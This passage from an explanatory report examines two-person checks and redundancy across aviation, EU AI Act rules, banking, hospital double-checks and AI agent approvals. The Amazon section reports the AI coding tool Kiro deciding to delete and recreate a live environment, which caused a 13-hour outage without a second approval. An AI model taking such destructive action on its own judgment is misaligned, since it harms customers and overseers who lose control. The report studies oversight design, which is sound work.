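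Another option was to employ enough people to do 80% of the work by hand, which NATS estimated would cost £10.75 million a year. On these figures, the extra staff would pay for themselves only if they prevented an outage of this size every seven to nine years. NATS also expected manual entry on that scale to introduce more errors.

### What reliability calculations leave out

Downer objects more to the calculations engineers base on redundancy than to redundancy itself. Engineers multiply the failure rates of separate parts and get a figure far too small for any laboratory test to confirm. The calculation assumes that the parts fail independently, but nobody has measured whether they do, and the assumption is easy to forget once a regulator has accepted the result.

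Different designs reduce this problem without removing it. Engineers have to decide which differences matter, for example whether two systems should use different wires or whether one should avoid wires altogether. Designers with similar training may also assume the same normal conditions. If they all build engines to withstand birds of up to 4 pounds, a 20-pound swan will stress any of those engines, however else they differ. Using different kinds of input can help more. Some aircraft measure altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite signals, although one violent shock could still damage several instruments.

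Adding parts also adds ways to fail. Downer imagines an aircraft that can fly on one engine, with engines that each have a 10% chance of failing during a flight. One failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. Each engine therefore has a 1% chance of exploding and a 9% chance of simply stopping. With n independent engines, the chance of losing the aircraft is

P(loss) = (1 − 0.99ⁿ) + 0.09ⁿ

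The first part is the chance that at least one engine explodes, and the second is the chance that every engine stops without exploding. The total is 2.8% for two engines and 3.9% for four. The probabilities are deliberately unrealistic, but Boeing used a similar argument for giving the 777 two engines.

Redundant parts also need someone or something to choose between them, and that choice can be wrong. In the Kegworth air crash of 1989, one of a British Midland 737's two engines failed and the pilots shut down the working one. An arbiter who settles disagreements between two reviewers can make a similar mistake by rejecting the correct answer.

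Airliners are very safe, and these criticisms have to be consistent with that. Downer attributes the safety to regulators relying mostly on experience with earlier aircraft and requiring new ones to resemble them closely. On this view, the calculations get some of the credit that belongs to lessons from decades of flying and accidents. The FAA partly answers the criticism by warning that independence may not exist in practice and asking manufacturers to study it. It also says that meeting the numerical target is not enough if experience shows that the failure can occur. But manufacturers' studies of independence depend heavily on engineering judgement and don't usually produce a measured correlation to use in the calculation.

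### Two pilots, or one

The two-pilot cockpit works somewhat like a four-eyes rule, although the second pilot does not formally approve every action. The second pilot can take over if the other falls ill, and also checks the other's decisions. A system that replaces one of these functions may not replace the other.

Having more people in the cockpit doesn't guarantee that they will notice different things. In 1972, the crew of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 became so absorbed in a faulty landing-gear light that nobody noticed the autopilot had disengaged. The aircraft flew into the Florida Everglades, and 101 people died.

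European rules require two pilots on commercial jets and on aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps, so that long flights need fewer pilots. They argue that cockpits are already highly automated, and that new equipment could reduce the lone pilot's workload and detect if that pilot became incapacitated. One pilot can already be alone at the controls while the other uses the toilet or rests for up to 45 minutes.

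In *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) assessed the risks of flying with one pilot at the controls for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). They drew on interviews, a survey and two simulator experiments, using a design in which one pilot would be away from the controls for 150 minutes. In one scenario, the pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the mistake was corrected only after the other pilot returned and they reviewed the decision together. The researchers found no technology or procedure that could fully replace this kind of cross-checking.

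The sleeping pilot was also a weaker backup than one already in the next seat. People can remain groggy for up to 35 minutes after waking, and most participants found it hard to follow a rule that kept the newly woken pilot out of decisions. The available sensors were less reliable than a fellow pilot at detecting incapacitation, especially when it was only partial. An earlier simulation suggested that a fellow pilot notices it after about 90 seconds on average.

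The evidence on engine fires was less clear. Crews handled a fire equally well after an interrupted rest, but the resting pilot was already awake when it began. Manufacturers had also not given the researchers details of some planned systems. Rutten and colleagues therefore concluded that nobody could currently demonstrate that flying with one pilot would be equally safe, but they did not show how much more dangerous it would be.

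They also expected no economic benefit under the current limits on pilots' flight time. Airlines would have to pay for new automation and training, and savings might appear only if regulators let crews work longer, which would relax another safeguard.

EASA accepted that, with current cockpit designs, flying with one pilot could not be sufficiently shown to be as safe as flying with two. In June 2025 it said it needed more research and new technology before it could recommend single-pilot operations on large airliners, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025). The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, considered the idea stalled for the time being, according to FLYER's *EASA report undermines single pilot airline ops... for now*. Dubois wrote in *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe* that projects such as Airbus's Dragonfly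 might remain in research for some years.

EASA's test puts the burden of proof on those who want to remove the second pilot. An organisation that wants to replace a human reviewer with software could apply the same test by asking separately whether the software can do the reviewer's work and whether it can catch the remaining person's mistakes.

### What carries over to AI decisions

The FAA's treatment of independence would work well for AI decisions. An organisation would count two checks as one until someone had shown that they fail on different cases, and would look for anything the checks share, such as training data or an incomplete case file. The air traffic failure is a reason to ask what happens to a case that defeats the first system, because passing the same document to a second copy of the same model may repeat the failure.

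Voting is harder to transfer to AI decisions. A flight computer has a specified task, so channels that work correctly give nearly the same number, and a large difference indicates a fault. Two AI systems may give differently worded answers that are both acceptable, or reach different conclusions where the rules leave room for judgement. Someone then has to decide whether the answers really disagree before choosing the better one. A conventional program that blocks an AI system's outputs outside fixed limits can restore a clear specification, but only for the behaviour those limits cover.

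Aircraft engineers can also measure how often a pump or sensor fails over many flight hours. An AI model doesn't wear out as these parts do, and its error rate depends on the cases it receives, which may differ from those in a test. Developers also replace models often, so a model may not be in use long enough to build up a service record like an aircraft's.

Organisations have some advantages over aircraft designers. An aircraft has to keep flying when two channels disagree, which is why a third is so useful. A payment or an arrest can often wait, so two checks may be enough if a disagreement stops the decision until someone investigates. Most organisations also have much less demanding targets than one failure in a billion hours, so they can plant enough errors in a test to show whether they meet those targets.

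## Approval by two people: the rules and the procedure

Most decisions made with AI can wait long enough for two people to approve them. European Union law includes a two-person rule for one use of AI, identifying people at a distance. Banks and some police forces have used similar rules for longer. The protection such a rule gives depends especially on what each person has to look at and whether the software can act without them.

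### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to oversee every AI system the Act classes as high-risk. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it. The Act also expects them to be aware of automation bias. It requires a second person for "remote biometric identification systems", which identify people without their active involvement by checking their faces, voices or other physical traits against a database.

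Article 14(5) forbids an organisation from acting on such an identification until at least two "natural persons" have "separately verified and confirmed" it, according to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*. A natural person is a human being, so a second AI system cannot be one of the two. Both people must confirm the match, so either can stop the action. Like Detroit's reviews, the rule covers only positive matches, so it does not correct cases where the system or a reviewer has rejected a true match.

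The article does not define "separately". A loose reading would allow the two people to review in sequence, as long as each compares the faces. A stricter reading would require them to review in parallel, with neither seeing the other's answer first.

Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, seems closer to the weaker reading. As reproduced by DATUREX, a German data-protection firm, it allows the two people to come from the same organisation or different ones, and one of them can be the person operating the system. It also says that the requirement should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and that automatically recording the two verifications in the system's logs could be enough. Such logs show which accounts confirmed a match and when, but not whether the second person compared the faces. A confirmation four seconds after the first would be a reason to doubt that they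 did.

If the operator counts as one of the two approvers, the rule is cheaper but weaker, because the operator chose the photograph and ran the search, and may already expect a match. A small company could also use a reviewer employed by the software's supplier, but that reviewer has a commercial reason to trust the product.

Both people need the "necessary competence, training and authority". A shop manager with no training in comparing faces would not qualify, however senior. A trained examiner would not qualify either if their boss ignored refusals. The article sets no pass mark or minimum training, so organisations must decide what is enough.

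The supplier has to provide for all this when designing the system. It can build the safeguard into the software, specify steps for the customer to take, or do both. For example, the software could withhold a name from investigators until two different accounts had confirmed the match, which would be much harder to skip than an instruction in a manual.

### Who has to follow it

The European Commission's *Biometrics* gives examples of remote identification, such as software identifying a burglary suspect from a security-camera image or a broadcaster searching its archive for public figures. Unlocking a phone with a face does not count, nor does a roadside check that compares a driver's fingerprint with the one on their identity card.

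The two-person rule covers a stadium's system if cameras on the walls film an incident and staff later search a database for the offenders. It does not cover a camera at the entrance that looks for banned fans, because visitors actively step in front of it, even though a false match there could send an innocent fan home. The rule therefore depends more on how a system captures people than on how much harm a mistake would do. AI systems that assess people for benefits or loans can also be high-risk, but Article 14(5) does not require two people to check their results.

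In law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, the two-person requirement does not apply where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. The exception isn't automatic, but the article gives no test for what counts as disproportionate. A country might exempt anything from urgent searches for missing children to every police search.

There is a reasonable case for some flexibility, because a small force may not have two trained examiners on duty at night and a delay could be dangerous. But the wrongful arrests described earlier all followed police searches, so a broad exemption would remove the second reviewer where a false match can put someone in jail. A broadcaster labelling old footage could then face a stricter approval rule than a detective looking for someone to arrest, although the rest of Article 14 would still apply.

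### When the rule takes effect

The two-person rule does not apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it to 2 December 2027, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026. Lawmakers postponed the rule partly because European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards for high-risk systems. By October 2026 those bodies had published one, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, since updated). The new date applies even if the remaining standards are unfinished, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on a further extension.

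Many existing systems will have more time to comply. A system already on the market before the new date comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. A police force could therefore use an older system without a second reviewer until then, even in a country that does not use the exception. A private company that never significantly changes its system might not have to comply at all.

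The European Commission has also consulted on its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Under the draft, a supplier could not avoid the high-risk category simply by adding human review. Splitting a system into smaller ones would not work either, because the Commission would assess them together if their combined output influenced the decision. The guidelines don't settle how separate the two verifications have to be, because they deal with classification.

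### How banks and police divide the work

The checker of a bank payment can usually compare the maker's entry with something definite, such as an invoice. A loan decision is harder to check, because two competent people can look at the same company and disagree about whether it will repay.

In the 2023 version of its minimum requirements for risk management (MaRisk), Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, generally requires two votes in favour of a loan that carries significant risk. One vote comes from the department that brings in business and the other from a department independent of it. If the votes differ, the bank must refuse the loan or refer the decision to a more senior level. Management can allow a single vote for lending that poses little risk.

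The two departments have different incentives. A loan officer who wants to close a deal may be too optimistic about the borrower, and the second voter has less reason to share that optimism. But if the borrower has supplied false accounts, both may believe them.

Detroit's police procedure has three reviewers, but they all compare the same two faces for the same department. The supervisor has more authority to reject a candidate, but not necessarily better evidence. This arrangement would probably meet the AI Act's minimum of two people, if all the reviewers had suitable training and the Act's word "separately" allows review in sequence. The German loan rule does more to make the two judgements different, but Detroit's later requirement for independent evidence gives better protection against a convincing lookalike.

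Adding AI to a maker-checker system can remove one of the two people. If an AI system prepares a payment and an employee approves it, the bank's records still show a maker and a checker, but only one person has looked at the payment. The AI Act avoids this by requiring two people in addition to the system. An organisation that adapts an older approval rule has to decide whether to require two people or to let an AI system perform one of the two steps.

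### A procedure for AI decisions

Suppose a company's accounts department uses an AI agent, a system that can use other software to carry out tasks. The agent proposes to pay €48,000 to a supplier whose bank details changed last week. The company wants two people to approve the payment.

The approval software first saves a fixed copy of the proposal, including the amount, the recipient, the account number and the reason for paying. The agent can withdraw the proposal and submit another, but it can't edit a proposal during review, because the two approvers might then read different versions without realising it.

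Both approvers should have the original invoice, the contract and the record of earlier payments. If they see only the agent's summary and it leaves out a change of bank details, both are likely to miss the fraud. One of them could also phone the supplier to get evidence that does not depend on the invoice. That approver should use the number in the old contract, since a fraudster may have put a false number on the new invoice.

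Each approver records a decision and a short reason before seeing the other's. The software can enforce this by hiding the first answer until it has the second. It should also offer "can't tell" as an answer, because someone who has to choose between yes and no may approve a case they don't understand. Separate records also let the company measure how often both approvers miss the same planted errors.

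The approval has to apply only to the exact payment that both people agreed to. One way to ensure this is with a hash, a short code calculated from the full contents of the proposal. The software stores the code with each approval and calculates it again just before paying. If anyone has changed a digit of the account number, the codes will not match and the software stops the payment. Each approval should also work only once, or the agent could send the same approved payment twice.

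An approval should expire too, because circumstances can change even when the proposal does not. Two engineers might sensibly approve deleting a test database on Monday. By Thursday a colleague may have moved customer records into it, and the same command would do serious damage.

Two-person approval doesn't help if the agent can make payments another way. The payment system has to reject any instruction that lacks two valid approvals, and the agent must not be able to create approvals or change the two-approval requirement. The person who gave the agent its task can reasonably be one of the approvers, but the other must be another human, not the agent.

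If the approvers disagree, the company holds the payment and sends both approvers' reasons to an arbiter. It should choose the arbiter in advance, so that the requester can't keep asking new reviewers until one approves. Repeated requests can defeat a second check even when every reviewer is fairly good. Suppose one approver has wrongly approved a harmful payment, and each possible replacement for the other has an independent 10% chance of making the same mistake. The chance that at least one of five replacements approves is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

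Emergencies need a faster route. One authorised person could act alone after writing down the reason. The software would immediately alert a second person and cancel the special permission after, say, an hour. Someone else would review the action the next day, which can discourage misuse and show whether the emergency was real. One person should always be able to stop a payment without a second approval.

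The company also has to watch how often people use the emergency route. In the earlier example with 100 harmful decisions among 10,000, two independent checkers let one through. If 5% of decisions skipped both checks and were as likely as the rest to be harmful, another five would get through, which is more than the checkers would miss.

### How an AI tool avoided a second approval at Amazon

In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, let an AI coding tool called Kiro change a live system. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems*. The outage lasted 13 hours and affected a service that customers use to examine their cloud costs. Employees told the newspaper that Amazon treated its AI tools as extensions of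 the engineers using them and gave the tools the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval for the change, although they normally would have.

Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It described the interruption as brief and extremely limited, affecting one service in one of its 39 regions, and said it had received no customer inquiries. It told reporters that Kiro requests authorisation by default and that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected.

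The two sides disagree mainly about whether to blame the AI, but they agree that excessive permissions allowed the change to go ahead, which matters more for an approval rule. Kiro's default request for authorisation would not have fixed this on its own, because the request goes to the developer using the tool, so only one person approves the change.

Amazon is right that a person with those permissions could also have deleted the system. But an engineer working by hand would have had to choose that step, and might have hesitated. Handing the task to an agent can remove that chance to hesitate, which makes a second approval more useful.

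Amazon afterwards introduced mandatory peer review for "production access" (access to live systems). This should help, but how much depends on what the colleague reviews. If the colleague approves only an engineer's access, an agent using that engineer's account could still delete something that nobody else had considered. Requiring the colleague to review the deletion command itself would prevent this.

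### Amazon's rules for AI-assisted changes

A second dispute followed in March 2026, after several failures of Amazon's shopping website. One lasted six hours and kept customers from checking out or seeing prices. The *Financial Times* reported that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, had told staff in an email that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a more senior engineer to sign off on changes they had made with AI. Amazon denied to *Fortune* that it required such sign-off. *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026) covers both the report and the denial.

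Amazon also said in a statement that reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools were false. It said that none of the incidents involved code written by AI and that only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

AI had a larger role in the internal documents, as reporters described them. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that a document prepared for a meeting about the outages originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents going back months, but the reference was removed before the meeting. Treadwell also wrote that Amazon had not fully established safeguards for using generative AI, and that it would add "controlled friction" to changes affecting the most important parts of the shop. The public evidence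 doesn't show whether the sign-off rule was a firm requirement, an early plan or a misunderstanding.

A senior reviewer might not have caught the mistake that Amazon did acknowledge. If the reviewer had consulted the same outdated wiki, both engineers would probably have accepted the bad advice. Looking at the system's current configuration would have been a better check, and a less experienced colleague could have done it.

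Amazon's broader 90-day "code safety reset" required engineers to document each change and get two reviews before putting it into use, according to NDTV, which cites a *Business Insider* report on internal documents. The reset covered about 335 "Tier-1" systems, those that directly affect shoppers. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* adds that these included ordering and payments, and that the rule was a temporary measure while Amazon worked on longer-term safeguards.

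As reported, the 90-day rule depended on which system an engineer was changing, whether or not AI had helped, so it can be consistent with Amazon's denial that it had introduced special approval requirements for people using AI. Such a rule is also easier to enforce than one based on AI use, because engineers may not remember or admit that an AI tool suggested part of a change, but the company can tell which system the change affects. The disadvantage is that even small, routine changes to those systems need two reviews, which takes up reviewers' time.

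By June 2026, Amazon was giving its AI agents their own identities. Its logs now record that an agent acted on behalf of a particular employee, instead of showing only the employee's name, according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*. With separate identities, a company can give an agent fewer permissions than its user and prevent it from approving its own changes. Amazon puts more weight on accountability, and holds the person who deployed an agent responsible for any outage it causes, even if nobody approved each step. That may make employees more careful about what they let agents do, but it does not require a second person to approve a command before it runs on a live system.

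## Do two people catch more of a machine's errors?

Rules like the AI Act's are based on the assumption that a second person will catch much of what the first misses. Psychologists have tested this by asking people to supervise a machine alone or in pairs, and in several experiments the pairs did little or no better than individuals. The results depended a lot on what each partner knew about the other's work and whether anyone would look at their own.

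### Pairs in a simulated cockpit

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka first tested people working alone. Students flew a very simple simulated aircraft, using a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching a map and some gauges. Half had a computerised aid that announced when something needed a response.

The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events, and students who had it missed 2.4 of those six on average, compared with 0.2 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed 3.9 of them on average, although they knew that the gauges were always right and that the aid was not always right. Students who felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility tended to make more errors of both kinds. Over all 100 events, though, students with the aid did somewhat better, with about 89 correct responses compared with 84 for those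 without it.

For the next experiment, Skitka recruited 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. The aid again missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. On average, participants overlooked 1.85 of the events the aid missed and followed 3.25 of the wrong instructions. A second crew member made no significant difference to either number.

A small sample probably doesn't explain this. If one person misses 1.85 events out of six, two people acting independently would both miss only about 0.6. With 48 crews of each kind, and as much variation between them as Skitka found, the study would very likely have detected a difference that large. It could easily have failed to detect a smaller benefit, such as half an event per crew.

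Skitka also varied the training. Students told only that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges followed 3.84 of the six wrong ones on average. Those told that they must check followed 3.31, which was not a reliable improvement. Those taught about the typical errors people make with such aids, and how to avoid them, followed 2.59. This last training didn't help students catch events the aid failed to announce, perhaps because there was no instruction to prompt them to remember the warning. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction had no effect on either kind of error.

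Even the best-trained group obeyed more than 40% of the wrong instructions. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of the research, similarly concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which it found in experts as well as novices and in teams as well as individuals. Skitka's result suggests, however, that the right training can reduce the bias.

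Skitka's crews were closer to one operator with a distracted helper than to two people approving a payment, who can each stop it. The participants were students with a few minutes' practice. Only the pilot could press the buttons, so a co-pilot who noticed something had to speak up, and the co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to work through. The experiment also didn't record who was watching what, so it can't show whether the pilots relaxed because they had a partner.

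### Partners who check less

*Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, by Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, describes a 2016 experiment at the Technical University of Berlin that measured how much people checked an automated system. The researchers gave 36 people three jobs to do at once in a simulated chemical plant: ordering supplies, changing coolant, and supervising an automated system that diagnosed the state of the reaction chambers. Participants had to click on two instrument readings to verify a diagnosis, so the researchers could count every check.

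Some participants worked alone. Others believed that a partner at the next workstation was supervising the same system, and that only their joint result would count. People working alone fully checked 112.3 of the 144 diagnoses on average, and people who thought they had a partner fully checked 84.6. The gap widened during the 48-minute session because the solo participants checked slightly more over time and the others slightly less.

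The researchers then combined the records of the supposed partners, counting a diagnosis as checked if either person had checked it. Pairs covered 125 diagnoses, not significantly more than one person working alone. If each partner had checked as much as the solo participants did and chosen diagnoses independently, the pairs would have covered about 137. Social loafing therefore roughly halved the improvement they might have made.

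An experiment with 36 people is too small to show that the other half was worthless. Taken at face value, the pairs left 19 diagnoses unchecked, compared with 32 for one person, and an organisation might well pay for that improvement. But the automation never failed, so there were no errors to catch.

Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two further experiments. People who shared the monitoring and expected only a team result found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and their combined performance was no better than one person's. Another group also shared the work but expected to be told their individual results afterwards. They checked about as much as people working alone, and their pairs outperformed a single person.

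That comparison is the best evidence in these studies for what goes wrong. Both groups had partners, so having one was not enough to make the check fail. People seem to try less hard when nobody can tell their effort from their partner's.

### A task where pairs did much better

In 2023, McMullan, Urwin and colleagues found only nine quantitative studies of two-person checking outside healthcare (*Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*). None showed that two people detected more errors than one, and most were of only fair quality.

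A later experiment, reported in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), had a different result. About 60 people searched noisy images, made to resemble breast X-rays, for a hidden letter E. Only one image in ten contained an E, and participants had no other task. Some worked alone, while others believed they were the first or second of two inspectors who would not see each other's marks.

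One person working alone found 40% of the targets, and a pair found 71%. The members of a pair individually found 50% and 46%, so they had not slackened and if anything did slightly better than people working alone. Two fully independent inspectors with those rates would have found 73% between them, so the real pairs were very close to independent. Pairs also spent nearly twice as long on each image. They made 3.0 false marks per 320 images, compared with 1.6 for one person, which is roughly the increase expected when either of two checkers can raise an objection.

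In a companion experiment, second inspectors could see marks that supposedly came from the first. Cymek had scripted the marks to be correct for three quarters of the session and then omit the last nine targets. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds per image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors. But they found about three of the nine unmarked targets, practically the same number as people working alone, so the partner's good record had not made them noticeably worse at finding what the partner missed.

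Competing tasks may explain why the chemical-plant pairs did worse. In 2022, Cymek and Manzey ran a similar comparison with people who had three tasks at once. Participants who saw the results of an almost faultless partner checked substantially less themselves, and they didn't put the saved effort into their other tasks. Those who couldn't see their partner's results did not cut back. In both versions, the pairs still caught more errors than one person working alone.

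How reliable a partner seems also affects how carefully people check. In an older study that Cymek describes, people who proofread a document after a highly reliable colleague spent less time on it and missed more errors, but this did not happen when the colleague was less reliable. This is a problem for reviewing accurate AI systems, because their accuracy gives reviewers a reason to stop looking.

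A robot partner can have a similar effect. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, asked 42 students to look for defects on circuit boards. Half received boards that a robot had apparently inspected first, with about 95% of the defects marked. This group found, on average, 3.3 of the five defects the robot missed, while people working alone found 4.2 of the same five. Both groups uncovered almost all of each board and took their time, so the difference would not have shown up in a log of their activity.

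### How much slack a second reviewer can afford

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US officials moved quickly to put more guards at nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that extra guards could make the facilities less secure. Each added guard raises the chance that one of them is working for the attackers. Guards may also relax because the others are there, and managers who feel well protected may take more risks.

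The worry about insiders matters less when every approver has to say yes, but the argument about relaxing applies directly. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004), a reply to Sagan, sets out the numbers behind that argument.

In Sagan's example, a single guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If each of n guards independently stops an attack with probability e, the force stops it with probability 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ. Bunn objects that subtracting a fixed amount guarantees that adding guards eventually makes the force worse, because six guards would stop nothing. If each added guard instead lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15% of its current level, the force improves up to five guards and then declines only slowly.

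| Guards | Each guard, losing 15 points per addition | Whole force | Each guard, losing 15% per addition | Whole force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 60% | 84% | 64% | 87% |
| 3 | 45% | 83% | 54% | 90% |
| 4 | 30% | 76% | 46% | 92% |
| 5 | 15% | 56% | 39% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 33% | 91% |

Bunn also points out that effectiveness might rise with numbers, since guards who expect to lose a fight may run away, and that nobody had public data on which curve is right. Sagan claimed to have shown only that more guards could do harm, not that they would. Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated the argument in *How a System Backfires* and found that infiltration could make a growing guard force less effective overall. Relaxation among the guards mainly wasted some of the extra guards and made the infiltration problem worse.

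Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of harmful decisions when working alone, as in the earlier example. If their misses are independent, the pair does worse than one person only if each relaxes enough to miss more than about 32%, since 0.32 × 0.32 is about 0.1. The loafing in Cymek's 2018 experiments would put them just past that threshold. A reviewer who catches 90% alone but a quarter fewer in a pair catches 67.5%, so two of them would together miss 10.6%.

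Correlated errors shrink the margin a great deal. If the correlation between the two reviewers' misses is 0.5, the pair does worse than a single reviewer once each misses more than 17% of the machine's errors. So a fairly small loss of effort, which a manager might not notice, can cancel the benefit of a second reviewer who tends to find the same cases hard.

None of these experiments tested groups of four or five, where Sagan's version predicts real harm. Human Reliability's *Checking, checks, second checks, double checks and independent checks* gives an anecdote about an industrial site that responded to a recurring mistake by adding a third check, then a fourth, and eventually a seventh, though the consultant telling the story admits that the number may be exaggerated. Everyone checked at the same time, probably assuming that somebody else was doing it properly.

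### Double checks on hospital wards

Nurses often have to get a colleague to check a high-risk drug before they give it. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the research on whether this prevents errors. It found 13 studies, few of them randomised, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *Double Check on Double Checks* (2019), and concluded that there was too little evidence to show that two checkers were better than one. According to *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units*, most of the comparisons had not established whether the two nurses checked independently.

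In a 2021 study, Westbrook and colleagues examined double-checking by watching nurses give drugs to children in hospital. According to Human Reliability's summary of the results, nurses complied with the double-checking rule more than 90% of the time, but only 1% of administrations involved an independent check. The first nurse usually gave the answer away by asking something like "Can you check this is morphine 5mg?" Where the rule required a double check, the researchers found no significant link between double-checking and fewer errors.

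The study did find slightly fewer errors when nurses chose to double-check a drug that didn't require it. Perhaps people look harder when they have a reason to ask for a second check. The nurses who asked may also have been more careful anyway, which an observational study can't easily rule out.

The hospital evidence is mostly about a weak form of the check, so it doesn't show that a second person can't help. *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly*, from the patient-safety organisation ECRI, reports that a single check detected 54% of errors involving the wrong vial, while a double check by two nurses detected all of them. For wrong doses based on a patient's weight, detection rose from 9% to only 33%. Those errors are harder to notice because the nurses have to redo the calculation, not just read a label.

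An older study on real wards, cited in *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, found 2.12 errors per 1,000 drugs with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. That is a 29% reduction, or one error avoided for about every 1,160 double checks. The researchers doubted whether such a small difference mattered clinically.

Under pressure, people may do very little of the check. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that nurses could still have caught at the double check, none of which they caught. In 14 cases the two nurses checked the step that was wrong and didn't notice the error, and in the rest the check apparently never covered that step. In another simulation, *Opioid Room of Horrors*, the typical participant carried out one of the seven items in the double check.

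Laziness is not the only explanation. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* lists frequent interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the main barriers. Human Reliability gives an example its author remembers from observing hospital wards as a researcher. Two nurses were left with 12 patients overnight, two of whom needed constant one-to-one attention, and the nurses were still supposed to double-check every intravenous infusion.

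### Three approvals for one wrong payment

In August 2020, Citigroup meant to pay about $8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, but by mistake it also sent them nearly $900 million of its own money. One person had entered the payment, another had checked it, and a third, more senior, had approved it, which was one step more than the usual maker and checker procedure.

Citigroup sued to get the money back, and the 2021 ruling by the federal court in New York describes what happened. The payment software could process the interest only by treating the whole loan as if Revlon were repaying it, so staff had to divert the principal to an internal account. All three people believed that filling in one field would do this, but the software required three. It warned them that funds would leave the bank but didn't show the amount.

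Unlike the failures in Berlin, this one could have happened even if all three people had worked hard without seeing each other's answers, because they all misunderstood the same screen. A fourth approver with the same training would probably have made the same mistake. Someone whose job was to compare the total leaving the bank with the interest due would have seen a figure more than a hundred times too large, even without knowing anything about the software.

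### What seems to help

Reasonable evidence supports hiding the first reviewer's answer to prevent loafing, at least when people have several tasks, but the effect on the final result is less certain. In the last quarter of Cymek's two 2024 experiments, pairs found 70% of the targets when the second inspector worked blind and 67% when they saw marks. The marks came from a script and included no false ones, so the results can't show how far a colleague's real mistakes would mislead someone. Dutch researchers comparing the two methods in breast screening found that blinding led to marginally more detected cancers and slightly more false alarms.

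The case for individual feedback is stronger. In *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013) found that people working with a partner loafed less when they expected feedback on their own performance. In Cymek's 2018 experiments, pairs regained their advantage when they expected such feedback. In both cases, the promise of feedback was enough. It is unclear whether the effect would last through months of routine approvals, particularly if reviewers noticed that the promised feedback never came.

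To give real feedback, an organisation has to record each person's verdict separately and know the right answer in at least some cases. It can create such cases by planting errors. Airport security software already does this by inserting images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags. The fakes are also meant to make weapons a less rare sight, because people searching for something very rare tend to miss it when it appears. Cymek suggests planting errors for inspection teams too, but did not test this on pairs. Bunn similarly proposed using mock attacks at nuclear sites to measure how well guard forces of different sizes perform.

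Reviewers also need time set aside only for checking. People loafed most in the experiments where they had other tasks, and Parasuraman and Manzey found that people become complacent about automation when they must divide their attention among several tasks. An engineer who approves an AI agent's commands between meetings works in conditions more like those of the chemical-plant experiment than those of the search for the letter E.

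Giving the two reviewers different tasks would have been the obvious remedy at Citigroup. It should also discourage loafing, since psychologists have found that people try harder when their contribution doesn't duplicate someone else's. Human Reliability recommends something similar for chemical plants. At one site, its consultants moved the second check from the end of the process to the middle, so that the checker took part in the work and the next person would notice a poor check. They also favour having checkers record something they have to look at, such as the pressure, instead of initialling a box. These are sensible ideas from practice, but Human Reliability gives no error rates from before and after.

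Dividing the work also has a drawback. If one approver checks only the bank details and the other only the amount, neither item gets a second check. Where both kinds of error are serious, both people need to check the whole decision, perhaps with one starting from the original invoice and the other from the bank's record of past payments.

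## One person and one AI: the evidence from breast screening

There are two reasons to replace one of two human reviewers with an AI. The AI doesn't become less careful because someone else is also checking, and the cases that are hard for it may differ from those that are hard for people. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly in breast screening, because two reviewers were already standard there and missed cancers usually come to light later.

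In Britain, the National Health Service (NHS) invites women aged 50 to 70 every three years for a mammogram, a breast X-ray. Two trained readers examine each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration, and some centres also arbitrate when both readers want a recall. Failing to recall a woman with cancer is a missed error, and recalling a healthy woman is a false stop.

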